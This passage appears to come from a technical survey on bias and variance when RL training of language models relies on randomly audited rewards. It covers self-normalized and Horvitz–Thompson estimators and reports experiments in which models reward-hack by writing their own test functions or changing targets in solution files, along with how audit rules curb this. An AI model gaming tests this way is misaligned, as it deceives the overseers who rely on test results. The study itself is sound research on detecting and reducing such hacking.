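For a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, the mean of the kept groups averages 14.9%, so the error averages −0.099. For a success rate of 95%, it averages +0.099. If μ is below 1/G, every kept group's mean overestimates μ, because a kept group contains at least one right answer and so has a mean of at least 1/G. Near μ = ½, the error in groups of eight averages only about 5.5% of the distance between μ and ½.

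The revised paper states that the result applies only to the kept groups. Without that condition, the group mean and the centered advantage are both unbiased.

An error in the average advantage does not by itself reveal what happens to the update. Since dropped groups would have contributed nothing,

E[update] = P(kept) · E[update | kept] + P(dropped) · 0,

and therefore

E[update | kept] = E[update]/P(kept).

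This proves the earlier result for trainers who retry each prompt until they get a mixed group. The relative weights of the prompts change, but the update direction on each prompt stays the same.

Replacing dropped prompts with random new ones instead keeps the weights the same. Okonkwo and colleagues prove this with Wald's identity. Under this identity, the expected total of a random number of draws equals the expected number of draws times the average per draw, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the draws so far. Here each draw is a prompt, which contributes its ordinary update, or zero if its group is dropped. In their runs, replacing prompts this way generated 2.4 to 2.9 times as many outputs as ordinary GRPO.

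Retries distort the update far more when audits are random. With groups of eight and a 1% audit rate, a group has unequal rewards 3.9% of the time for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 0.4% of the time for one with a 5% success rate. Retrying therefore gives the harder prompt about ten times the weight of the easier one, with or without normalization. When audits are rare, the chance of keeping a group is about Gpμ. Dividing the nearly equal weights above by this chance gives a multiple of ∇μ/μ, the gradient of log μ. Davis and Recht derive the same objective for a method that samples answers until it has a fixed number of correct ones and trains only on those.

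Some filters also drop groups whose updates are not zero, which reweights prompts even if the dropped ones are replaced. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) ranks prompts by the variance of their groups' rewards and keeps the highest until they account for a set share of the total variance, because penalty terms dominate the updates from low-variance groups. Suppose a simple filter of this kind keeps only fully checked groups of eight with two to six right answers. With centered advantages and replacement of dropped prompts, a prompt with a 50% success rate keeps 97% of its expected update, while one with a 5% success rate keeps 26%.

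### Groups of 8 or 16

The order-1/G theorem gives neither the constant in the error nor the group size at which the bound begins to hold. In Gupta's example with independent results, σ∞ is 0.287, so the limit is −0.087. The exact updates in the earlier table still have the opposite sign for groups of 8 and 16. At G = 8, the error is more than twice the size of the limit, and the update does not get close to the limit until G = 64.

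Corrected rewards show the same gap. In the example from Li and colleagues with equal numbers of hacks and failures and a 28% audit rate, the normalized push toward hacking was slightly positive in groups of eight. The same calculation gives −0.06 for groups of 16, and the limit for large groups is −0.11. Doubling the group size is therefore enough for the audits to discourage hacking in this example. At a 1% audit rate, the limit is still negative, at −0.02, but the push toward hacking in groups of eight is almost as strong as without audits.

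## What statistics knows about ratio and self-normalized estimators

Statisticians have long studied dividing a weighted total by the sum of its own random weights, a simpler normalization than dividing by a standard deviation. They can calculate the direction and size of the resulting bias, and how much this division reduces variance. Most of their results concern a single estimate of a single number, whereas a training run makes thousands of estimates and changes the policy after each one.

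### One estimator in two fields

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. If an output has probability π(y) under the distribution of interest and q(y) under the one that produced the samples, its weight is w = π(y)/q(y). In a survey or an audit, the weight is w = Z/p(y), where Z is 1 if the item is observed and 0 if not. Khan and Ugander (2023), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, point out that the two fields use the same estimators under different names. In both, the weight w has mean 1 and the weighted reward wr has mean μ. Define two averages over n independent outputs:

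A = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ and B = (1/n) Σ wᵢ.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is A, and the self-normalized estimator is A/B. Dividing by B helps, even though its mean is known to be exactly 1, because A and B tend to be too high or too low together. Khan and Ugander give the example of ten items that are all worth 1, where nine are each observed with probability ½ and one with probability 0.00001. If the rare item is observed, A jumps from around 1 to around 10,000, while A/B stays at 1.

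Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, retell a well-known story by the statistician Debabrata Basu that makes the same point. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only Sambo, a typical one, and multiplying by 50. The circus statistician insists on choosing the elephant at random, with probability 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the others. If Sambo is drawn, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is 100/99 times his weight. If Jumbo, the largest, is drawn, the estimate is 4,900 times his weight. The estimator is unbiased, but every estimate it can produce is far too low or far too high. The self-normalized estimator multiplies the chosen elephant's weight by 50.

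### The size and direction of the bias

Subtracting μ from the self-normalized estimator gives

A/B − μ = D/B, where D = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − μ).

D has mean zero, so the bias is exactly E[D(1/B − 1)]. London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, start from this identity to prove that the bias is at most a constant divided by n. To get the leading term, note that B is close to 1 in a large sample, so 1/B − 1 is approximately −(B − 1). Products of terms from different outputs average to zero because the outputs are independent. This leaves

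bias ≈ −(1/n) E[w²(r − μ)].

For audits, w² has mean 1/p(y) once the output is fixed, so

bias ≈ −(1/n) E[(r − μ)/p(y)].

The estimate is too low if good outputs are audited less often than bad ones, and too high if they are audited more often. This happens because auditing a rarely audited output increases the divisor B along with A. If rarely audited outputs tend to be good, the estimate rises less when the judge happens to see many of them than it falls when the judge sees few.

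If all audit rates are equal, the leading term is −(1/(np)) E[r − μ], which is zero, and every higher-order term is zero too. The self-normalized estimator is then the plain average of the audited rewards, which has mean μ whenever there is at least one audit. If there are no audits, the estimator is 0/0. If the code returns 0 in that case, the bias is −μ(1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100, this is negligible at a 10% audit rate but −0.37μ at 1%. In a group of eight with a 1% audit rate, it is −0.92μ.

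Even with equal audit rates, the average verdict can be biased if the number of audits depends on the verdicts. Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet (2017), in *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators*, consider a reward that is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a sampler that stops at the first 0. The average of the observed rewards has mean 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, instead of 0.5. A trainer who audits a prompt's outputs one by one until the judge finds a failure, then averages the verdicts, would underestimate the pass rate in the same way.

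### The Hartley–Ross bound

In 1954, Hartley and Ross published a bound that needs no approximation. Write R = A/B. Since RB = A,

Cov(R, B) = E[A] − E[R]E[B] = μ − E[R],

so the bias is −Cov(R, B). A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and therefore

|bias|/SD(R) ≤ SD(B) = √(Var(w)/n).

For audits, Var(w) = E[1/p(y)] − 1. With equal rates, this gives

|bias|/SD(R) ≤ √((1 − p)/(np)).

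The bound depends mainly on np, the expected number of audits. At a 1% audit rate, 10,000 outputs give 100 expected audits, and the bias is at most a tenth of the standard error. At the same rate, 100 outputs give one expected audit, and the bound is 0.995 standard errors, which is too loose to rule out a large bias.

The bound needs no information about the rewards, so it can be far above the actual bias, which for equal rates is almost zero in large samples. With unequal rates it can be much tighter. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are worth 1 and the judge audits them 5% of the time, while the other half are worth 0 and the judge audits them 50% of the time. This could happen if an automatic filter considers most bad outputs suspicious. With n = 100, the leading bias is

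−(1/100) · [½ · 0.5/0.05 − ½ · 0.5/0.5] = −0.045.

The variance of w is 10, so the bound is 0.32 standard errors, and the bias is about 0.27 standard errors. The bound of London and colleagues uses only the range of the rewards and the variance of the weights, and it allows a bias of 0.66 in the same example.

### How much variance it saves

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator has variance

(1/n)(E[r²/p(y)] − μ²).

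For the self-normalized estimator, replacing B with 1 in D/B gives a large-sample variance of

(1/n) E[(r − μ)²/p(y)].

The first estimator's variance depends on how far rewards are from zero, and the second's depends on how far they are from their mean. If most outputs deserve a 1, random variation in the number of audits makes the Horvitz–Thompson estimate fluctuate even when every verdict is the same. The table gives n times the variance for pass/fail rewards at a 10% audit rate. In the middle column, passes earn 0 and failures earn −1, and the trainer adds 1 back to the final estimate.

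| Success rate | Horvitz–Thompson, rewards 1 and 0 | Horvitz–Thompson, rewards 0 and −1 | Self-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.19 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 4.75 | 4.75 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 8.19 | 0.90 |

At a 90% success rate, self-normalization reduces the variance by a factor of nine. At a 10% success rate it reduces the variance only slightly, and in a batch of 100 this advantage disappears. This is because the variance of an average of m audit verdicts is proportional to 1/m, and with ten expected audits the mean of 1/m is about 11% above 1/10.

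The middle column shows that choosing a different zero point can save almost as much variance without any bias. More generally, a trainer can choose a reference value b before the audit and use

b + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − b).

This estimator applies the first section's correction to an easy-to-compute reward, here the same value b for every output, so it is unbiased. With b = μ, its variance equals the large-sample variance of the self-normalized estimator. Self-normalization in effect sets b to an estimate of μ from the same sample, and reusing the sample this way causes its bias.

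In the example with unequal audit rates and n = 100, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator has a mean squared error of 0.0975, all of it variance. To leading order, the self-normalized estimator has a variance of 0.0275 and a squared bias of 0.002, so its mean squared error is about 0.03. Summing over all possible numbers of audits instead gives it a bias of −0.049 and a mean squared error of 0.038. Half of this error comes from the 8% of samples in which the judge sees none of the good outputs and the estimate is 0.

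A fixed reference value does better still. The best value here is 0.95, close to the reward of the rarely audited outputs, because their large weights then multiply a small difference. It lowers the mean squared error to 0.00725 with no bias. A trainer would have to estimate this value from earlier batches, but the exact choice is not critical, since a value of 1 gives an error of 0.0075.

### When self-normalization increases the error

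Self-normalization does not always reduce variance. Datta and Polson cite a standard survey textbook for three situations in which it does: the values lie close to their mean, the number of observations is random, or large values have low observation probabilities. If large values have high observation probabilities, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator can be more accurate, because r/p varies little. It is exact if r is proportional to p and the number of observations is fixed.

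Khan and Ugander tested this on records of 2,896 Swiss municipalities. They observed each municipality with a probability proportional to its area and estimated the means of wooded area, which is strongly correlated with total area, and industrial area, which is only weakly correlated with it. The table gives the root mean squared error over 100,000 simulated surveys.

| Estimator | Wooded, 50 expected observations | Wooded, 250 | Industrial, 50 | Industrial, 250 |
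|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson | 68.4 | 27.8 | 2.51 | 1.07 |
| Self-normalized | 95.3 | 39.3 | 2.52 | 1.06 |
| Adaptively normalized | 61.5 | 23.1 | 2.45 | 1.01 |

For wooded area, self-normalization increased the error by about 40%. The third estimator comes from a family that Hale Trotter and John Tukey considered in 1954, which divides the weighted total by

(1 − λ)n + λ Σ wᵢ.

Setting λ = 0 gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and λ = 1 the self-normalized one, but λ can also lie outside this range. Khan and Ugander prove that n times the variance approaches

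Var(r) + E[(1 − p)/p · (r − λμ)²].

The method estimates the best λ from the data, uses it to improve the estimate of μ, and repeats. This converges to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator plus a correction for observing more or fewer items than expected. The result is the reference-value estimator with b = λμ, where b is estimated from the same sample.

In large samples, adaptive normalization is never worse than either of the older estimators. With equal audit rates it reduces to self-normalization. In the unequal example above, the best λ is 1.9, where λ = 0 gives Horvitz–Thompson and λ = 1 gives self-normalization. Khan and Ugander choose λ to minimize the variance and ignore the bias, which is of order 1/n. Rare audits in small groups produce small samples with many observation probabilities close to zero, and they warn that in such samples their estimator may reduce only the variance and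 not the mean squared error.

### Estimating the numerator and denominator separately

One way to address the problems a ratio causes can be to estimate its two parts from separate samples. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, reviews several methods that do this and explains their purpose. In ordinary importance sampling of a non-negative quantity, sampling in proportion to rπ would give an estimate with zero variance. Doing this exactly requires knowing the quantity being estimated, but a good sampler can come close. The self-normalized estimator has no such sampler, and even the best choice, proportional to π(y)|r(y) − μ|, gives a large-sample variance of (E|r − μ|)²/n.

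For an event with a probability of 1%, the smallest possible variance of the self-normalized estimator is 0.0004/n, compared with 0.0099/n for plain sampling. With separate samples, the numerator and denominator can each have a nearly ideal sampler, so the variance of the ratio can approach zero. Owen instead writes μ as the solution of E[w(r − μ)] = 0 and estimates the positive and negative parts of r − μ with different samplers. The variance of this method can also approach zero, and it avoids the often difficult step of sampling from a close approximation to π.

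Separate samples do not help a trainer who simply draws them at random. In the earlier example with a 90% success rate and a 10% audit rate, the variance of A/B with independent A and B is approximately

(1/n)[8.19 + 0.81 × 9] = 15.5/n,

nearly twice that of Horvitz–Thompson and 17 times that of self-normalization. The errors in A and B no longer cancel. The bias also returns, because E[A/B] = μE[1/B], which is above μ by Jensen's inequality. These methods address a problem that audits usually don't have. In Owen's setting, the weights are known only up to an unknown constant, so some division is unavoidable. A trainer who chose the audit rates knows the weights exactly and has no need to estimate a denominator.

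### Capping as the other trade

A cap also accepts bias in exchange for lower variance. Suppose n outputs all deserve a reward of 1 and the trainer caps the audited reward 1/p at c. The average of the capped rewards has mean cp and variance c²p(1 − p)/n, so its mean squared error is

(1 − cp)² + c²p(1 − p)/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best cap,

c = 1/(p + (1 − p)/n).

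At a 1% audit rate with 100 outputs, the best cap on the weights is about 50, which reduces the mean squared error from 0.99 at the full weight of 100 to 0.50.

Nedelec and colleagues derive the general version of this result. If a sampler tries an action k times and the action's reward has mean r̄ and variance V, the best multiplier for the observed average is r̄²/(r̄² + V/k). With the mean and variance of an audited reward, this multiplier equals cp, the factor by which the best cap shrinks the estimate. They stress that the formula is only theoretical because it requires the mean being estimated.

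For pass/fail rewards at a single audit rate, a cap lowers the mean squared error of the reward estimate, but the update contains no more information about which outputs are better. As an earlier section showed, the cap has the same effect as a lower learning rate. When rewards or audit rates vary, a cap can also reduce noise in the update's direction, but it has the effect of capping the true reward at pc and can change which output is preferred.

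The best cap also depends on the sample size. With 10,000 outputs it rises to 99, and the improvement nearly vanishes. Keeping the cap at 50 then gives a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.0099 without a cap. London and colleagues observed this effect in simulations of ranked recommendations with 1,000 to 1,000,000 logged records, where the error of their capped estimators stopped falling as the data grew, while the errors of the plain and self-normalized ones kept shrinking. From 10,000 records on, a self-normalized estimator had the lowest error of the methods usable in practice.

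### Comparing the methods on the same data

Nedelec and colleagues compared capping the weights at 10 with self-normalization on a standard control problem, in which a cart must balance a pole. They estimated the expected reward of a final policy from 300 attempts, 30 by each of ten earlier versions of the policy, and repeated this 400 times.

| Estimator | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Plain importance sampling | 236.7 |
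| Capped | 87.3 |
| Self-normalized | 43.2 |
| Self-normalized and capped | 32.8 |
| Fused | 25.4 |
| Fused and self-normalized | 7.9 |

Both biased methods improved greatly on plain importance sampling, and self-normalization helped more than capping. But the fused estimator, which is unbiased, did better than either method or their combination. It divides by an attempt's average probability under all ten policies instead of its probability under the policy that produced it, so a tiny probability under one policy no longer creates an enormous weight. Nedelec and colleagues prove that this averaging never increases the variance. Self-normalizing the fused estimator reduced the error by a further factor of three.

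Fusing applies to audits if the audit rate changes from batch to batch. Suppose a trainer audits half of the batches at 1% and the other half at 19%, and the policy barely changes in between. Dividing every audited reward by the average rate of 10% is still right on average over the batches. For outputs whose true reward is 1, the variance is 8.2/n, compared with about 52/n when each reward is divided by its own batch's rate.

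In simulated blackjack, self-normalization reduced the mean squared error from 0.126 to 0.044 in one setting and from 0.091 to 0.054 in another. Fusing alone made little difference there because the policies were more alike. The paper's optimal unbiased weights did slightly worse than the fused ones once both were self-normalized, which shows that the best unbiased weights do not necessarily make the best self-normalized estimator.

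### Learning from a fixed set of data

An estimator that is accurate for one policy can still lead a search over many policies to a poor choice. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) studies learning from the logs of an existing system, such as one that places advertisements. The log contains outcomes only for the choices the system made. The learner looks for a new policy with the lowest estimated loss, weighting each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of making the logged choice divided by the old policy's.

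"The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning" shows that a learner can lower the unbiased estimate of its loss without finding better choices. Its example has k possible inputs and k possible outputs. The correct output has a loss of −2, every other output has a loss of −1, and the old system chose uniformly at random. If every input in the log is different, a policy that repeats the logged choices has importance weights of k and an estimated loss of −k or lower. With k = 1,000, that estimate is −1,000 or lower, while the best possible policy has a true loss of −2.

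Adding 2 to every loss creates a different problem. Losses are now 0 or 1, and a policy that avoids every logged choice has an estimated loss of exactly 0, the same as the best policy. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting, where the learner lowers its estimated loss through the weights instead of through better outcomes. Self-normalization prevents both problems because the estimate is a weighted average of the observed losses. It stays within their range, and adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the estimate.

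They tested the idea on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. A model trained on 5% of the labelled data produced the log in four passes over the training set. Both learning methods capped the weights and penalized high variance, but only one self-normalized. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs.

| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
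|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| Without self-normalization | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| With self-normalization | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Full labels | 0.657 | 2.830 | 1.187 | 0.222 |

The differences between the two methods are statistically significant on all four datasets. The average weight, which should be 1, confirms the cause. On TMC, learning without self-normalization led to policies with an average weight of 2.8 when losses were negative and 0.000 when they were positive. In the positive case, the test error was 17.3, worse than random guessing. With self-normalization, the average weight was 0.94 and the error about 2.1 in both cases. Removing the variance penalty from the self-normalized method raised the error on TMC from 2.07 to 3.61.

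These results support self-normalization when a learner optimizes against the same data many times. Policy gradient training usually draws new outputs and audits for every batch, so the policy has little opportunity to overfit to which outputs happened to be audited. That risk returns if the trainer takes many steps on one batch. If plain audited rewards are never negative, making every audited output more likely raises the estimated reward, even if those outputs are no better than the rest.

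### From one estimate to an update

A self-normalized policy update divides the weighted sum of reward times score by the sum of the weights:

ĝ = Σ wᵢ rᵢ s(yᵢ)/Σ wᵢ.

The bias formula still applies, with r s in place of r and ∇μ in place of μ. If the audit rates are equal and batches without audits contribute nothing, the expected update is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)∇μ, which has the correct direction. The self-normalized update is the Horvitz–Thompson update multiplied by np and divided by the actual number of audits, so the two point in the same direction in any batch from a single prompt. Most of the variance that self-normalization removes is therefore in the length of the step.

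When audit rates differ between outputs, the expected self-normalized update can point in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a one-parameter policy chooses each of two outputs half the time. The first is worth 1 and is audited 5% of the time, and the second is worth 0.9 and is audited 50% of the time. The true gradient toward the first output is 0.025. In batches of 100, the leading bias term is −0.043, so the expected update is approximately −0.018 (exactly, −0.021), which favors the worse output. The Horvitz–Thompson update is noisier but has the correct mean.

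A reference value avoids this problem too. The update

(1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − b) s(yᵢ)

is unbiased for any b fixed in advance, because b then acts as a baseline. The trainer can even use a self-normalized estimate of the mean reward as b, provided it comes from earlier batches or from the other outputs in the batch.

### How the errors accumulate

Mean squared error weights squared bias and variance equally. This makes sense for a single estimate, but bias matters more over a training run because systematic errors add up while random errors partly cancel. If T updates have a constant bias β and independent noise with standard deviation σ, the accumulated bias is βT and the accumulated noise has standard deviation σ√T, so the bias overtakes the noise after (σ/β)² steps.

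In the example where good outputs are audited 5% of the time and bad ones 50%, the self-normalized estimate of the mean has a standard deviation of 0.166 and a bias of −0.045 per batch. The accumulated bias overtakes the accumulated noise after about 14 steps. The Hartley–Ross bound implies that this takes at least n/Var(w) steps, which is 10 here. After about 35 steps, the accumulated squared error exceeds that of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, even though the self-normalized estimate is more than three times as accurate in each batch.

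The problem comes from normalizing every batch separately. If the trainer collected all 1,400 outputs from those 14 batches and normalized once, the bias would be −0.003, and the noise would be the same as for the average over 14 batches. A policy gradient algorithm has to update after each batch, so it cannot collect outputs for this long before normalizing, but it could compute the divisor or the reference value from many past batches.

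Some accumulated bias does no damage because it only shortens the steps. In the 14-step example, a one-parameter policy that chooses between the good and the bad output would keep moving toward the good one, with an expected update about 9% too short. But in the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, every step moves the policy in the wrong direction on average.

*BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence on repeated updates. If the chance of drawing a whole sample were proportional to its average weight B, the self-normalized estimator would be exactly unbiased, because E[B · A/B] = E[A] = μ. To approximate this, the method splits the data into small pools and carries one item from each pool to the next, choosing it with probability proportional to its weight. The bias falls exponentially with the number of pools discarded at the start. The method then averages the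 results over random reorderings of the data to recover some of the lost precision.

In a test with 16,384 samples from a seven-dimensional distribution, this reduced the bias by a factor of almost 10 but raised the mean squared error by around 20%. A milder setting reduced the bias to about a third of its original value but raised the mean squared error by 10%.

Cardoso and colleagues then used the estimator in training, where it produced better models over many updates despite being slightly less accurate in a single use. They trained models to generate images of handwritten digits for 100 passes over the data, using either self-normalized or bias-reduced gradients. With bias-reduced gradients, the average log-likelihood on validation images (higher is better) was −90.4 instead of −91.5 in the smaller model and −90.1 instead of −92.9 in the larger one. The paper gives no margins of error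 for these figures. The comparison also doesn't completely isolate the effect of bias, because the new estimator changes the noise as well.

The accumulation argument is only approximate, because the bias does not stay quite constant and the noise does not only average out. The bias changes as the policy learns, and it disappears if all outputs reach the same reward. Noise does lasting harm because each random step changes the policy that generates the next batch, so later gradients start from a different point and do not simply undo the earlier error. A run of unlucky audits can make a good output so rare that the policy stops producing it, and then no later audit can reward it. Noise also limits the step size, as an earlier section showed. Noisy unbiased corrections have reduced accuracy in training runs.

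## What training experiments have found

Proofs and exact calculations describe one update at a time. In a training run, each update changes the policy that generates the next batch, so a bias can build up, fade or make no difference to the final model. Few experiments have tested this with randomly audited rewards. In the most direct ones, Li and colleagues trained language models on weighted audits with and without normalization.

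### Weighted audits with and without normalization

The experiments use two environments. In LeetCode, the model solves programming problems and can hack by supplying its own test function. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment of the earlier examples, the model combines given numbers to reach a target and can hack by changing the target in its solution file. The models have 4 billion parameters in LeetCode and 3 billion in Countdown-Code. Nearly all runs started from a checkpoint where about a quarter of the outputs were hacks, and lasted 40 steps. In the main comparisons, the judge checked 33% of the passing outputs in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues committed to a main measure and a decision rule for each comparison before starting its runs.

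Two of the Countdown-Code runs differ only in normalization. Both used random audits with the 1/p correction, so a caught hack received a reward of −5.94. Hacks fell to 0.82% of outputs in the last ten steps with centered advantages, but stayed at 19.06% with standard-deviation normalization.

The table compares these two runs with three others that used the same random seed. The middle column repeats the average push toward hacking from the earlier example of four hacks and four failures. A positive number means that hacks are reinforced.

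| Training method | Push in the example | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit, normalized | −0.468 | 0.12% |
| Weighted rewards, centered | −0.25 | 0.82% |
| Weighting after normalization | −0.468 | 2.19% |
| Weighted rewards, normalized | +0.016 | 19.06% |
| Unweighted whole-group audits, normalized | +0.206 | 50.12% |

Hacks almost disappeared where the push is negative, stayed near their starting level of 25% where it is close to zero, and doubled where it is clearly positive. One example group cannot represent a whole batch, but the calculation roughly matches the order of the outcomes.

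Normalization also changes step lengths and prompt weights, so the runs at 0.82% and 19.06% differ in more than the bias of their updates. Slow learning probably doesn't explain the 19.06% run, because its share of hacks had levelled off. Normalization doesn't preserve hacks by itself, since the fully audited run used it too. The most likely cause is the combination of normalization with rare, large corrections, as expected from the saturation argument.

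A single run per method is weak evidence for the exact figures, especially when the push toward hacking is near zero. Li and colleagues ran three fully audited seeds in LeetCode, giving a caught hack the same reward as an ordinary failure. When all of a group's passing outputs are hacks, this removes the push toward hacking but does not reverse it. Hacks ended at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of outputs, so a second seed of the normalized run could have ended well away from 19%.

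Another LeetCode experiment, with normalization on throughout, compared whole-group audits with separate audits at the same rate. According to the earlier calculation, separate audits are better when the penalty for a caught hack is heavy. In two seeds with a penalty of −11.5 and a 40% audit rate, the hack rate over the last ten steps was 39 and 32 percentage points lower with separate audits. With a penalty of 0, where the calculation gives whole-group audits a slight advantage, the difference over three seeds was too small to distinguish from chance. The two schemes also differ in noise, so bias may not account for the whole effect.

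Li and colleagues also tested whether the push predicts training outcomes more generally. They calculated it on about 1,000 prompts at a run's starting checkpoint and used its sign to predict whether hacks would end below 2% of outputs or at 10% and above. The prediction was correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. They did not compare this method with a simpler rule. The size of the push predicted outcomes less well than its sign. One auditing rule had a more negative push than another in every phase of training but still ended with more hacks, 47.8% against 31.3%.

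### Unbiased corrections that cost accuracy

The same experiments contain evidence against unbiased corrections. Li and colleagues propose a rule that uses the audit budget on whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing outputs, where a hack gains the most from normalization. In a group of eight, a single passing output has an advantage of 2.47, while each of six passing outputs has an advantage of 0.54. A caught hack receives −0.8, with no 1/p weight.

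This low-pass rule is biased because it rarely audits groups in which most outputs pass and does not correct for this. It is also much less noisy than a random audit, since the batch almost completely determines which groups go to the judge.

In Countdown-Code, the low-pass rule and both unbiased corrections nearly eliminated hacks, but the final models differed in accuracy on 1,000 new problems. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of the low-pass rule, in percentage points.

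| Training method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards, centered | −6.1 | −11.8 | −7.3 |
| Weighting after normalization | −8.0 | −11.5 | −10.0 |
| Full audit, normalized | +2.1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |

Some models trained with the unbiased corrections wrote longer answers and hit the length limit, but these cut-off answers explain almost none of the gap. When Li and colleagues let the models from the weighted-reward comparison finish their cut-off answers, only 9 of 1,779 were correct.

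The full audit is the important control because, on any given batch, weighting after normalization has the same expected update. The fully audited models stayed within about two points of the low-pass rule, which used 28% as many judge calls, so the expected update probably doesn't explain why weighting after normalization did badly. The remaining difference between weighting after normalization and a full audit is the randomness of the audits.

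A further run gave groups with few passing outputs a higher audit probability and kept the correction unbiased by dividing it by each group's own probability. At about the same budget, accuracy rose by 6.8 points and came within 1.2 points of the low-pass rule. The run used a single seed, and choosing the probabilities took another 5,250 judge calls beyond the training budget of 1,498.

The inference is less direct for weighted rewards, because those runs used centered advantages while the full audit used normalization. Centering itself does not seem to be the problem, since the low-pass rule also worked with centered advantages, beating weighted rewards by 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two seeds with test results.

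The runs by Li and colleagues do not show how the randomness harms training. Noisy updates may push the policy into places from which it recovers slowly. Gradient clipping and the adaptive optimizer are both nonlinear, so they can also turn noise in an unbiased gradient into bias in the parameter step.

The benefit of the biased rule also depended on the audit rate. When Li and colleagues reduced the LeetCode budget to 10% of passing outputs, the low-pass rule no longer worked, and hacks ended at 40% and 45% of outputs in two seeds. At the same budget, weighting after normalization reduced hacks to 0.8%, and multiplying the low-pass rule's changes to the advantages by 3.1 reduced them to 0.04%, each in one seed. At 10%, the unaudited hacks gained more than the audited ones lost, so a larger correction was needed to offset the difference.

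The loss of accuracy did not appear in LeetCode. At the 33% budget, the low-pass rule and weighting after normalization led to about the same accuracy on new problems. However, accuracy in LeetCode barely changed even in runs where hacks had become dominant, so a loss would have been hard to detect in this comparison.

### Rewards corrected for known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues studied misjudged rewards instead of audited ones. Their checker scores every output but sometimes gets the verdict wrong, passing wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and failing right ones with probability ρ⁻. If r̃ is the verdict, the corrected reward is

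r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

Its mean is the true reward, just as the mean of an audited reward is. The correction subtracts one constant from every reward in a group and divides by another, and normalization removes both. For any a > 0, the group mean of a r̃ + b is a m + b and its standard deviation is aσ, so

(a r̃ + b − (a m + b))/(aσ) = (r̃ − m)/σ.

Correcting the rewards therefore does not change the normalized advantages, and the errors still distort the update through the divisor. The errors make rewards vary more than they should on prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. For a checker with ρ⁺ = 21.6% and ρ⁻ = 32.4%, they shrink the normalized update in large groups to 46% of the length it would have without errors on a prompt with a 50% success rate, and to 29% on one with a 90% success rate.

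The adjusted divisor removes this extra variation. The variance of the corrected rewards is the variance of the true rewards plus the variance that the errors add. El Mansouri and colleagues subtract an estimate of the second part:

Z = Var(r̂) − [r̄ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − r̄)ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺)]/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)²,

where Var(r̂) and r̄ are the sample variance and mean of the group's corrected rewards. The trainer then divides the centered rewards by √Z.

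Z is an unbiased estimate of the true variance, but 1/√Z is not an unbiased estimate of 1/σ, because 1/√Z is a nonlinear function of Z. The adjustment is accurate only in large groups. In a group of eight scored by the checker above, Z is 0.40 if four outputs pass. If six or seven pass, Z is negative, and the trainer has to replace it with a small positive number.

The main experiment trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Two existing reward models served as checkers, and their error rates came from a separate part of the data. The table shows accuracy after training.

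| Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected rewards | Corrected rewards, adjusted divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| AceMath-7B | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |

With the adjusted divisor, accuracy was about 2.7 points higher than without any correction. El Mansouri and colleagues also conclude from the drop to 72.82% that correcting the rewards alone does harm. By their argument, however, this correction leaves normalized advantages unchanged, so the first two columns should differ only because of chance or details of the code. They differ by 3.65 points for the first reward model, which is more than either gain from the adjusted divisor. A test with simulated errors fits the theory better. Accuracy was 75.73% without a correction, 75.44% with corrected rewards, 77.88% with both corrected rewards and the adjusted divisor, and 78.38% when the checker made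 no errors.

The results with centered advantages suggest another reason for caution. The experiments use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so with centering the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant and cannot change which outputs the reward favors. Even so, it raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 52.52% to 59.21% with AceMath-7B, where the constant is 1.7. With simulated errors of 10% and 20%, the corrected run reached 71.04%, while the run without errors reached 65.69%.

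The training loss penalizes moving away from the original model, and larger advantages make this penalty relatively weaker, which may explain the gains. Simply rescaling the advantages can raise accuracy by several points, so it is harder to attribute a difference between normalized and centered runs to bias.

### Learning from random rewards

Random rewards are a good test for hidden bias. If a coin toss sets every reward, the mean reward is ½ whatever the policy does, so the true gradient is zero. A policy that still improves consistently must be learning from something other than the reward.

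In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones.

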